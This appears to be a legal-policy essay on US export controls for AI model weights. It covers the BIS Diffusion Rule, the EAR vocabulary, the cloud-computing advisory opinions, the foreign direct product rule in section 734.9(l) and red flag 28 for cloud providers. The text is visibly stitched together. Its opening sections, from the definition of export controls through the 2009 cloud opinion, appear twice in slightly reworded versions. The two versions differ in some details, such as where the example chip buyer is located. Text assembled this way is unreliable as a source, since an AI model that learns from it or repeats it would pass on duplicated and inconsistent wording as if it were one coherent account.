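# Export controls on AI model weights and where a trained model falls under the law

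## Model weights, chips and what counts as an export

Export controls are laws that require a company to get its government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Governments wrote them for weapons and machine tools, and later for computers. In January 2025 the United States extended them to the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run the model needs them and its code. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls civilian goods and technology with military uses. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but the legal problem behind it remains.

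Suppose a company based in Abu Dhabi trains a model on chips it rents in a Norwegian data centre. The chips were made in Taiwan to an American design. The company's engineers direct the training from London and keep the finished weights on a server in Singapore. It is hard to say where the company made this model, because the computation happened in Norway, the engineers made their decisions in London, and the money came from Abu Dhabi. By the time a regulator takes an interest, the main thing left of the process is the file in Singapore.

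### What the holder of the weights has

BIS explained how training produces model weights when it justified its control on them in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. A developer first designs an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it as computer code. At this stage the outputs are close to meaningless. The developer then trains the model by running large quantities of data, such as text or images, through the code. An algorithm measures the error in each output and adjusts the weights, which set how heavily the result of one operation counts in the next. In the standard method, each weight w becomes w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the measured error and η is a small step size. The computer repeats this for many billions of weights, and the error falls.

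Most of the expense is in that repeated training, which produces a file of numbers, the weights. The architecture and supporting code are often public, and when they are not, a competitor may find it much easier to reconstruct them than to train new weights. BIS gave this as the reason weights are so valuable.

Someone who queries a model through an interface never receives its weights. The developer's server runs the model and returns an answer, and the developer can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and train it further for a purpose the developer would have refused, and the developer cannot shut it off. BIS based the Diffusion Rule on this difference. It warned that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, and it put no new restriction on access through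 interfaces.

### Five ways to claim a model

A legislator who wants to assign the Abu Dhabi company's model to one country has to choose which fact determines the assignment. Under a training test, the model falls under the law of the country where it was trained, which here is Norway. That location is fairly easy to establish because frontier training needs a large cluster of chips, which is hard to hide and slow to move. The test is harder to apply when a developer splits a run between data centres in two countries, or when another company trains the finished model further in a third.

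A storage test depends on where the weights are stored. If a company stores them in Singapore and an engineer copies the file to Ireland, both locations count. A delivery test depends on to whom or where somebody sends the weights. The company may train and store the model wherever it likes, and the law applies when it sends a copy to a customer in Brazil. If no copy is ever sent out, no government can regulate the model under a pure delivery test.

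Ordinary export control is closest to the delivery test, but it also depends on where the item was sent from. Villasenor writes in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* that jurisdiction in neighbouring fields of law tends to depend on location, while export control "primarily addresses movement". If controlled data is found on a server in Europe, whether anyone broke US export law will often depend on whether the data was sent there from the United States, so the law can treat two identical files on that server differently.

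States also claim authority based on a company's nationality or headquarters. In October 2023 BIS began requiring a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin. This basis for authority is practical because a parent company is easier to trace than the path of a file.

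The remaining ground for US authority is the origin of the equipment. The United States claims authority over the chips in the Norwegian data centre because of the technology used to make them. Whether that authority should extend to whatever someone computes on the chips is a much harder question, but BIS decided in the Diffusion Rule that it should.

### The vocabulary of the American rules

American law relies on more than one of these grounds. BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and an item is "subject to the EAR" if the United States claims authority over it. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes any item that is in the United States, even in transit, and any item of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made item is also subject to the EAR if it contains more than a permitted share of controlled American content or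 is the direct product of certain American technology.

On the natural reading, a model that a company trained in Oregon is of US origin and stays subject to the EAR after the company copies it to Dublin. If a model was trained in Dublin, a copy stored on a server in Virginia is also subject to the EAR. The regulations therefore already contain something like a training test and a storage test, though BIS does not use those names. The content rule limits the US share of a foreign-made item's value to 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned countries, with no allowance for some items. This works tolerably for a German server with American chips, but it is not obvious how to price the American share of a model that a French company fine-tuned from American weights. Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, except for some encryption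 and firearms files.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Whether it needs one usually depends on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an ECCN. Entry 3A090, for instance, covers chips above certain levels of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules, including chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for closed model weights, which are weights the developer has not published. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own fall into a residual class, EAR99, and can be exported to most places without a license.

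Several terms describe what a person does with the item.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically | A developer uploads weights from Virginia to a server in Ireland |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Irish subsidiary forwards those weights to Singapore |
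| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A Malaysian data centre sells its advanced chips to another Malaysian company |
| Release | Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, by inspection or in an exchange | An engineer opens an advanced chip's design files in front of a foreign visitor |
| Deemed export | A release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The visitor is a Chinese citizen and the office is in California, so the law treats the release as an export to China |

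The idea of release fits weights badly because it assumes that a person learns something by looking, as an engineer does from a blueprint. Access to weights matters if the person can run them, since nobody learns how to build a model by reading several billion numbers. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so whether it applies to weights can depend on which of these they most resemble. BIS classified weights as technology, as the E in 4E091 indicates.

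An export that requires a license under the list may still qualify for a license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Under one exception in BIS's Diffusion Rule, a seller could have shipped a buyer in Chile advanced chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without an individual license, if the buyer provided a certificate.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a license for specified transactions. For example, BIS could tell a chip designer that it needs a license to supply its newest processor to any customer in China, and the letter would bind only that designer. For foreign-made items, BIS may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

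The foreign direct product rule, which has about a dozen versions, reaches furthest. A foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software under US control, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Most versions add a condition about where the item is going or who will use it. If a Taiwanese factory makes AI chips on machines built with controlled American technology, BIS can claim authority over a chip the factory sells to a buyer in Dubai, even though the chip has never been in the United States and neither party is American. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS applied the same reasoning to model weights, treating the data centre like the factory.

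### Renting a computer before 2025

These terms all describe the movement of an item, but a customer who rents computing power receives none. In October 2008 an unnamed company asked BIS how the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing". BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or manuals that are not public, the usual export rules apply to those items. The provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. Cloud companies relied on the 2009 opinion for well over a decade.

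Under the one firm limit the opinion left in place, U.S. persons may not knowingly help with missile projects in certain countries or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. The ban covers services even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that one is giving such help. A cloud company that rents out processors without seeing what runs on them will rarely have that knowledge.

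Lawyers have tended to treat the customer as the exporter when it sends data abroad. Nixon Peabody (2011) told clients that the opinions put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider. The text of the 2009 opinion does not quite support that reading. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item out of the country. BIS reasoned that the user is the "principal party in interest" because it gains the main benefit from sending the data. But BIS took the user to be abroad, and a user abroad "cannot be the exporter". The provider is not the exporter either, unless it acts as the foreign party's agent, and BIS did not name anyone else. A customer inside the United States who sends its own data overseas would fit the definition, and the lawyers may have had that case in mind.

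The gap is wide for AI models. If a foreign company rents a cluster in Texas, trains a model on it and downloads the weights, those weights are data that result from using the computing capacity, which the 2009 passage covers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) likewise applies the passage to a customer who creates controlled technology on a provider's machines and then downloads it. Under the opinion's reasoning, neither the provider nor the customer is the exporter, even though the file crosses the border.

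The 2009 letter also addressed an existing BIS rule against remote use. A license exception called APP let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no physical or computational access to them. The company that wrote to BIS argued that cloud software assigns work to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS accepted this and held that the condition did not apply where providers could not distinguish access to individual systems. Its reason was that the restriction was impractical, and it did not deny that it could restrict remote use as a condition of an export. A developer of a frontier model reserves thousands of identifiable chips for weeks at a time, so I doubt the same argument would work today.

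## Model weights, chips and what counts as an export

Export controls are laws that require companies to get their government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. States wrote them for weapons and machine tools, and later for computers. In January 2025 the United States extended them to the weights of some AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are needed, along with the model's code, to run it. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls civilian goods and technology with military uses. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026, but how export law should treat a trained model is still unsettled.

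Suppose a company headquartered in Abu Dhabi rents chips in a Norwegian data centre. Its engineers direct the training from London and store the finished weights on a server in Singapore. The chips were made in Taiwan to an American design. It is hard to say where the company made this model, because the computation, the decisions and the money each came from a different country. By the time a regulator takes an interest, the main thing left of the process is the file in Singapore.

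### What the holder of the weights has

BIS explained how model weights are produced when it justified controlling them in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the Diffusion Rule. A developer first designs an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and writes it as computer code. At this stage the outputs are close to meaningless. Training then feeds large quantities of data through the code. An algorithm measures how bad each output is and adjusts the weights, which set how heavily the results of particular operations count. In the standard method, each weight w becomes w − η·(∂L/∂w), where L is the measured error and η is a small step size. Repeating this for many billions of weights over an enormous body of text or images reduces the error.

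Most of the expense comes from that repetition, which produces the weights, a file of numbers. The architecture and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, reconstructing them may be much easier for a competitor than training new weights. BIS gave this as the reason weights are so valuable.

When someone queries a model through an interface, the model runs on the developer's server, which sends back only the answer. The developer can log the exchange, refuse it or close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, copy it, and train it further for a purpose the developer would have refused, and the developer cannot shut it off. BIS based the Diffusion Rule on this difference. It warned that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere in the world instantly, and it put no new restriction on access through interfaces.

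### Five ways to claim a model

A legislator who wants to assign the Abu Dhabi company's model to one country has to choose which fact determines the country. Under a training test, the model falls under the law of the country where it was trained, which here is Norway. That location is fairly easy to establish, because frontier training needs a large cluster of chips, which is hard to hide and slow to move. But the training may not all happen in one country. A developer can split a run between data centres in two countries, and another company can take the finished model and train it further in a third.

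Under a storage test, the weights are governed by the law of the place where they are stored. If a company stores its weights in Singapore, Singapore's law applies, and if an engineer copies the file to Ireland, Irish law applies too. Under a delivery test, whether the law applies depends on to whom or where someone sends the weights. The company can train and store the model anywhere, and the law applies when a copy goes to, for example, a customer in Brazil. If no copy is ever sent out, no government can regulate the model under a pure delivery test.

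Ordinary export control is closest to the delivery test, but it also depends on where the item was sent from. Villasenor's *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing* contrasts it with neighbouring fields of law, where jurisdiction tends to follow location, whereas export control "primarily addresses movement". If controlled data turns up on a server in Europe, whether anyone broke US export law will often depend on whether the data came from the United States, so the law can treat two identical files on that server differently.

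States also claim authority based on a company's nationality or headquarters. In October 2023, BIS began requiring a license to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin. This approach is practical because a parent company is usually easier to trace than the path of a file.

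The remaining ground for US jurisdiction is the origin of the equipment. The United States claims authority over the chips in the Norwegian data centre because of the technology used to make them. Whether that authority should extend to anything computed on them is a much harder question, and BIS answered yes in the Diffusion Rule.

### The vocabulary of the American rules

American law relies on more than one of these grounds. BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and an item is "subject to the EAR" if the United States claims authority over it. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, this includes any item that is in the United States, even in transit, and any item of US origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made item is also subject to the EAR if it contains more than a permitted share of controlled American content or is the direct product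 of certain American technology.

On the natural reading, a model that a company trained in Oregon is of US origin and stays subject to the EAR after the company copies it to Dublin. If a model was trained in Dublin, a copy stored on a server in Virginia is also subject to the EAR. The regulations therefore contain something like a training test and something like a storage test, though BIS uses neither name. The content rule limits the US share of a foreign-made item's value to 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for the most heavily sanctioned countries, with no allowance for some items. This works tolerably well for a German server with American chips, but it is not obvious how to value the American share of a model that a French company fine-tuned from American weights. Published technology and software fall outside the EAR, with exceptions for some encryption and firearms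 files.

An item can be subject to the EAR without needing a license. Whether it needs one usually depends on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code called an ECCN. Entry 3A090, for instance, covers chips above certain levels of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US export rules, including any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The Diffusion Rule created entry 4E091 for closed model weights, meaning those the developer has not published. Items that are subject to the EAR but have no entry of their own fall into a residual class, EAR99, and can be exported to most places without a license.

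Several terms describe what a person does with the item.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including electronically | A developer uploads weights from Virginia to a server in Ireland |
| Reexport | Sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another | The Irish subsidiary forwards those weights to Singapore |
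| In-country transfer | A change of end user or end use within one foreign country | A Malaysian data centre sells its advanced chips to another Malaysian company |
| Release | Revealing technology or source code to a foreign person, by inspection or in an exchange | An engineer opens an advanced chip's design files in front of a foreign visitor |
| Deemed export | A release or other transfer of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The visitor is a Chinese citizen and the office is in California, so the law treats the release as an export to China |

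The idea of release fits model weights badly because it assumes that a person learns something by looking, as an engineer does from a blueprint. Nobody learns how to build a model by reading several billion numbers. The important question is whether the person can run the weights. The deemed-export rule also covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program, so whether it covers weights can depend on which of these they most resemble. BIS classified weights as technology, which is what the E in 4E091 stands for.

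A license exception, which is a standing permission with conditions, may remove the need for a license that the list requires. Under one exception in BIS's Diffusion Rule, sellers could have shipped a buyer in Chile advanced chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year without an individual license, based on a certificate from the buyer.

BIS can also impose a license requirement on a single company by sending it an "is-informed" letter that specifies which transactions need a license. For example, BIS could require one chip designer to get a license before selling its newest processor to any customer in China, and the requirement would not apply to the designer's rivals. For foreign-made items, BIS may give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

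The foreign direct product rule, which is actually about a dozen rules, reaches furthest. A foreign-made item comes under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified technology or software under US control, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is such a product. Most versions add a condition about where the item is going or who will use it. For example, if a Taiwanese factory makes AI chips on machines built with controlled American technology and sells one to a buyer in China, BIS can claim authority over the chip even though it has never been in the United States and neither party is American. BIS extended the same reasoning to model weights in the Diffusion Rule, with the data centre in place of the factory.

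### Renting a computer before 2025

All of these terms describe the movement of an item, but a customer who rents computing power receives no item. In October 2008 a company asked BIS how the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing", and BIS (2009) replied in an advisory opinion that lawyers still cite. BIS held that providing computational capacity is a service outside the EAR, because the provider ships or transmits no commodity, software or technology to the user. If the provider also sends the customer controlled software, or manuals that are not public, sending them is an export. Under the opinion, the provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality.

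The Bureau of Industry and Security still requires US persons to get a license before they knowingly help with missile projects in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere. This applies even to services that involve no item subject to the Export Administration Regulations. Knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that the help will support such work. A cloud company that rents out processors without seeing what runs on them will seldom have that knowledge.

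When a customer sends data abroad, lawyers have tended to treat the customer as the exporter. Nixon Peabody (2011) told clients that the opinions put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider. The text of the 2009 opinion does not fully support this reading. Under the EAR, an exporter is a person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item out of the country. BIS reasoned that the user is the "principal party in interest" because it gains the main benefit from sending the data. But BIS assumed that the user was abroad, and a user abroad "cannot be the exporter". BIS also excluded the provider, unless it acts as the foreign party's agent, and did not name any other exporter. A customer inside the United States who sends its own data overseas would fit the definition, and that may be the case the lawyers had in mind.

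The gap is wide for AI models. If a foreign company rents a cluster in Texas, trains a model on it and downloads the weights, the file crosses the border, but on BIS's reasoning neither the provider nor the company is its exporter. The weights are data that result from using the computing capacity, which the 2009 passage covers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) likewise applies the passage to a customer who creates controlled technology on a provider's machines and then downloads it.

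The 2009 letter also addressed an existing BIS rule against remote use. One license exception, APP, let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria got no physical or computational access to them. The company that wrote to BIS argued that cloud software assigns work to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell which user was on which computer. BIS accepted this and held that the condition did not apply where it was impossible to distinguish access to individual systems. Its reason was that the restriction was impractical, and it did not deny that it could attach such a condition to an export. A developer of a frontier model reserves thousands of identifiable chips for weeks at a time, so the same argument would be hard to make today.

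On 11 January 2011, BIS issued another opinion on cloud computing, which its *Advisory Opinions* lists as *Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports*. BIS concluded that a cloud provider is not an exporter and so makes no deemed export when its foreign network administrators monitor or screen controlled files that customers have stored. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that a person who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter without being an exporter, which is why the word "deemed" is there. He seems to be right about the wording. He also noticed that BIS had not addressed the liability of the customer who made the files accessible to the administrator. A developer that keeps its weights on somebody else's cluster is such a customer.

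BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014) comes closest to the way most people now use AI models. It covers users who run a program on the seller's server instead of downloading it. BIS found no export of software in this arrangement, because the foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back. Even foreign government users could run certain restricted encryption programs on an American server without a license, because the programs never left it. The same reasoning covers a chatbot, with the model as the program and the prompt as the data, so querying a model would export no weights. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models, in which the US government treated access as an export.

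BIS did add that such an arrangement might involve an export of technology. A model's answer that explained how to make a controlled chip would presumably be an example. The opinion bound only BIS, so a provider that exports no software to a user in Iran may still break Treasury sanctions by serving them, as Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out.

In June 2016 BIS amended the EAR itself to address the customer's side. Under the amendment, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a sufficient standard protects it and nobody intentionally stores it in a D:5 country. Latham & Watkins explains that the export takes place when the sender gives someone abroad, or a foreign person in the United States, the means to read the file, such as a password or a decryption key. A developer could therefore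 keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Frankfurt without having exported them, because the location of the key matters more than the location of the file. The rule helps less if the developer wants to run the model there, because a server ordinarily has to decrypt weights before it can use them.

These positions became awkward once BIS started to restrict advanced chips in October 2022. Buyers in China could no longer receive the chips, but they could generally still use chips in the United States or a third country remotely. BIS restricted that practice in its November 2026 remote access rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as a significant exception to the 2009 guidance. The control list also had no entry for model weights until January 2025, so it did not stop a company from training a model on rented chips and taking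 the weights home.

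## Models trained abroad on chips under US control

The January 2025 control required companies to get a license, or qualify for a license exception, before exporting the weights of closed frontier models. BIS applied it to weights trained outside the United States through a new foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l) of the EAR. This rule covered weights that fell under ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed models whose training took at least 10^26 operations, or individual calculations, if the equipment that produced them was subject to the EAR. Without the rule, a developer could have avoided the control by renting chips in Norway or Malaysia.

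BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model of that size without advanced chips, and it had found that many foreign developers were using, or intended to use, chips made directly with US technology. It also considered a model trained abroad as dangerous as one trained in the United States. Anyone who obtains either model's weights can use the model to get help with a chemical weapon or to build agents that carry out cyberattacks.

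### The data centre as a factory

Section 734.9(l) extended by one step the reasoning BIS already used to claim jurisdiction over foreign-made chips under section 734.9(h). It treated the data centre as the plant, its chips and servers as the plant's "major components", and the model weights as the product.

The link to the United States was easier to establish under 734.9(l) than under the chip rule. The chip rule requires BIS to trace the factory or its essential equipment back to particular US technology or software. Section 734.9(l) required only that the chips or servers be subject to the EAR, for any reason, and fall under one of nine entries on the control list. Chips that met both conditions had the same legal effect on the weights whether they were made in Arizona or Taiwan.

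The weights rule covered models trained abroad only if the chips were under US authority, and BIS extended that authority in the same document. Until then, the chip rule had covered foreign-made chips only if they were going to certain groups of countries, which did not include Malaysia. BIS widened it to chips going to any country. Without that change, a Taiwan-made chip sold directly to a Malaysian data centre might have been outside the EAR, in which case the weights trained on it would have been outside too. It is less clear how BIS would have treated a chip that the data centre had bought in 2023, before the change.

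BIS set no minimum share of training that had to happen on controlled chips, whereas the rule on American content has a 25 percent allowance. A developer that did most of its training on other hardware and finished on a few Nvidia servers could dispute the meaning of "produced", but had no percentage threshold to cite.

The destination condition in 734.9(l) excluded nothing, because it covered weights destined for "any location worldwide".

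### What happened to the weights afterwards

Weights that became subject to the EAR in this way remained so, no matter who held them. Each later reexport or in-country transfer could require a license, even if no American took part and no copy passed through the United States. For example, sending a copy from Malaysia to Indonesia and then to Vietnam could require a license for each step.

After a model's main training run, developers usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. They often also quantize it, which means storing each weight less precisely so that the model takes up less space and is cheaper to run. Because both steps change the weights, a developer that did this later work on chips outside US control could argue that the altered model is a new product and that the United States has no jurisdiction over it.

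BIS added a note to block this argument. Under the note, foreign-produced 4E091 items include those that someone has trained further or modified by fine-tuning, quantization "or other techniques". BIS explained that doing this later work on uncontrolled equipment would not change the model's status. The Malaysian model would have stayed under US authority even after a developer in Jakarta fine-tuned it on chips with no connection to the United States.

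The note is harder to apply to distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate the answers of an existing one. No weights pass between the two, so the new model could not easily be described as the existing one with further training. But "other techniques" is vague, and BIS might have tried to apply the note to distilled models.

### Authority without a license requirement

BIS pointed out that 734.9(l) gave it authority over a model without necessarily requiring a license. A company that trained a model in Malaysia and left the weights on the same machines had not exported, reexported or transferred anything. Moving the weights could require a license unless an exception applied. The only exception available for 4E091 was Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in the United States or one of the 18 listed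 allied destinations, which BIS treated as low risk.

Everyone else needed an individual license, and BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial, which means that it would normally refuse them. Section 734.9(l) mistakenly cites the review policy for chips, under which most countries could expect approval up to a quota of computing power. Such a quota makes no sense for a file, and BIS's explanation shows that it meant to apply the stricter policy for weights.

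### An Indonesian model trained in Malaysia

Suppose an Indonesian company trains a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, then wants to copy the weights to its own servers in Jakarta. BIS exempted closed models that published models had matched, so suppose also that this one is more capable than any published model.

The weights fit ECCN 4E091, the chips are subject to the EAR, and the data centre is outside the United States, so 734.9(l) applies. Sending the weights to Jakarta is a reexport. Indonesia was not a listed allied destination, so the company could not use the exception and probably could not have obtained a license. Opening an office or subsidiary in Tokyo would not have made it eligible, because the exception depended on where the parent company was headquartered. For the same reason, a Japanese company's subsidiary in Jakarta could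 have received the weights.

The company might have needed a license even before the file left Malaysia. The EAR treat releasing controlled technology in one foreign country to a citizen of another as a reexport to that person's country, called a "deemed reexport". BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or a listed allied destination. The Indonesian company's engineers did not qualify, so giving them access to the weights in Malaysia could have counted as a reexport to Indonesia.

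The Diffusion Rule did not restrict querying a model over the internet, so the company could still have left the weights in Malaysia and served customers in Jakarta from there.

Changing one fact at a time gives these results.

| Case | Under US authority through 734.9(l)? | License needed to send the weights home? |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian company, Nvidia chips, 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
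| The same company uses chips that are not subject to the EAR | No | No |
| The same company uses 8 × 10^25 operations | No | No |
| A Japanese company trains the original model in Malaysia | Yes | No, if it meets the security conditions of the AIA exception |

The second case is less common than it looks, because a chip can be subject to the EAR even if no American company designed or sold it. In May 2025 BIS issued guidance on Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* explains that BIS presumed these Chinese chips were foreign direct products under the EAR and that somebody had broken the rules in making them. If that was right, and if the chips fell under one of the nine entries, an Indonesian company that trained a model on Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's would still have produced weights under US authority. It would also have faced penalties just for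 using the chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* warned. The guidance and the Diffusion Rule never operated together, because BIS announced the rule's withdrawal when it issued the guidance.

In the case with fewer operations, the developer had to keep counting after the main run because BIS included fine-tuning and any other later training in the total. Another 3 × 10^25 operations would have taken the model to 1.1 × 10^26 and into ECCN 4E091. If the company did that extra training in Jakarta on uncontrolled chips, the outcome is uncertain. The controlled chips had performed most of the operations, but the model was not yet a 4E091 item when training on those chips ended, and BIS's note on later training covers models that were already 4E091 items.

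The Japanese company could have sent the weights to Tokyo without applying to BIS if it kept them in a facility that met specified security guidelines. The United States would still have had authority over them. The company would have needed a license to later sell a copy to a bank in Jakarta, and BIS would have applied the same presumption of denial.

### What BIS asked of cloud companies

Whoever moved the weights had to get the license. BIS also wanted help from chip rental companies, which are easier to find than their customers, but its 2009 opinion on rented computing complicated this.

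BIS responded with red flag 28. Red flags are numbered warning signs in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, and a company that ignores one will find it harder to claim ignorance later. Red flag 28 concerned providers that help train a 4E091 model for a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the United States and the listed allied destinations. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, apply for any required license or tell the customer to do so.

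This left the 2009 opinion formally intact, because BIS did not claim that renting out the chips was an export. It argued that the weights, being digital, were likely to be exported to a country that required a license, and that if nobody obtained one, the provider would have "aided and abetted" someone else's violation.

However, the provider can only have helped with a violation if someone else committed one. This may explain why BIS described the red flag more narrowly in its preamble, the explanation printed before the regulatory text. In that description, a US cloud company located in the United States trains a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign company and hands over the weights, which the subsidiary sends to its parent. The subsidiary is an exporter even under the 2009 reasoning, because it is in the United States and controls the transfer to its parent. Under the same reasoning,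 a foreign customer that downloads weights directly from a cluster in Texas is not an exporter, so the provider has not helped one.

The regulatory text has neither limit. It applies to anyone who provides "computing products or services" for the training, wherever they are, and to any customer based outside the listed destinations. Under the text, the operator of the Malaysian data centre should have asked the Indonesian company where the weights were going, although the preamble would have let it ignore the red flag. Law firms described both versions. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* gave the preamble's version, while National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) quoted the text and interpreted it as covering customers based anywhere outside the allied list. A regulation's text ordinarily prevails over its preamble, so a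 careful provider would have followed the text.

*The Parting Blow* also warned that the red flag could become "a vast expansion of the EAR" to cover training services inside the United States, depending on how the incoming administration treated it. *Throwing Away the Toaster* went further and called it a presumption that certain cloud services would lead to an unauthorized export, which in effect restricted what providers could offer Chinese companies. That seems to overstate the text, since a provider that asked and received a credible answer that the weights would stay in Texas could go ahead. But few providers would want to rely on such an answer from a Chinese developer, so the practical effect may have been close to what the article described.

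BIS imposed a firmer restriction through chip sales. The AIA exception also let companies in the listed allied destinations buy advanced chips without individual licenses, but each buyer first had to sign a certificate. The buyer promised to get BIS's permission before letting a company rent the chips to train 4E091 models if that company was located or headquartered outside those destinations, or had an ultimate parent outside them. The buyer signed once, and the seller had to file the certificate with BIS if the buyer's chips reached a total of 253 million TPP.

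If the Indonesian company had tried to rent from a Norwegian data centre that bought its chips this way, the certificate would have prevented the training. Under the red flag, a provider could allow the training but had to consider where the weights went afterwards. BIS could ask for the promise in the certificate without claiming that renting is an export, because the promise was a condition on the sale of a chip. The old APP exception for computers had worked in the same way.

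The certificate did not apply to the Malaysian data centre, because AIA was not available for chips sold to Malaysia. A Malaysian buyer could instead use the exception for small quantities, up to 26.9 million TPP a year, whose certificate contained no promise about renting. The quantity was too small for the missing promise to matter much. TPP is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. At 16 bits, 26.9 million TPP is about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. A run of 2 × 10^26 operations would take nearly four years on those chips at their theoretical maximum speed, which real training does not reach. A larger Malaysian operator would have needed a license or BIS's approval as a "validated end user".

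### Objections and replies

The obvious complaint about 734.9(l) is that it reaches too far. An Indonesian company, a Malaysian data centre and a server in Jakarta have little to do with the United States apart from the origin of hardware that somebody has already bought. The rule also applied to friendly countries. *Throwing Away the Toaster* notes that BIS left Iceland, Israel and much of the EU and Eastern Europe off the allied list, and gave them no clear way to join it. A Polish company that trained a frontier model on Nvidia chips in Germany would have needed an American license to bring its own weights to Warsaw, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial.

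BIS argued that the danger is the same wherever a model is trained, and that it had controlled only frontier models and had not restricted access through interfaces. This is a good reason to worry about a model trained in Germany, but it is less clear why Washington should decide whether that model can go to Poland, or why a Polish company should be considered so much riskier than a Spanish one. After the change of administration, BIS itself took up the diplomatic part of the complaint. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions and trade data, quotes BIS's May 2025 statement that the Diffusion Rule had harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". The Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, with the listed allies at the top, and BIS's criticism concerned that whole system, including the limits on chips.

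The legal argument for controlling these models was stronger than it may appear, because Congress lets BIS control items under US jurisdiction and a file of weights is plausibly an item. The remote access rule of November 2026 is more open to challenge on this point because, as WilmerHale point out, BIS appears to use it to regulate a service that non-US companies provide. But section 734.9(l) also depended on accepting that a file is the "product" of the chips that computed it, as a chip is the product of a factory. A chip factory is built to make chips, while a data centre runs whatever its customers give it. By the same logic, BIS could have claimed control over a drug design or a weather forecast, and only the wording of ECCN 4E091 limited the claim to weights. BIS never enforced section 734.9(l), so no developer had to test the argument in court.

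Enforcement would also have been difficult in practice because a training run in Malaysia produces no export record. BIS can learn about a shipment of chips from the seller, but only the developer and perhaps the cloud company know how many operations a training run used. BIS argued that worldwide chip licensing would help by showing the US government where advanced chips were, who used them and for what. Validated data centres outside the allied list would also have had to report their chip inventories and current customers twice a year and allow on-site reviews of their records.

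With these measures, BIS would probably have known which foreign data centres could train a 4E091 model, but it could not have told from them whether any had done so. A cluster training one large model for four months looks much like one training a dozen smaller models, and BIS let developers classify their own models. The rule would have worked best on companies that had something to lose in the United States, such as future supplies of chips.

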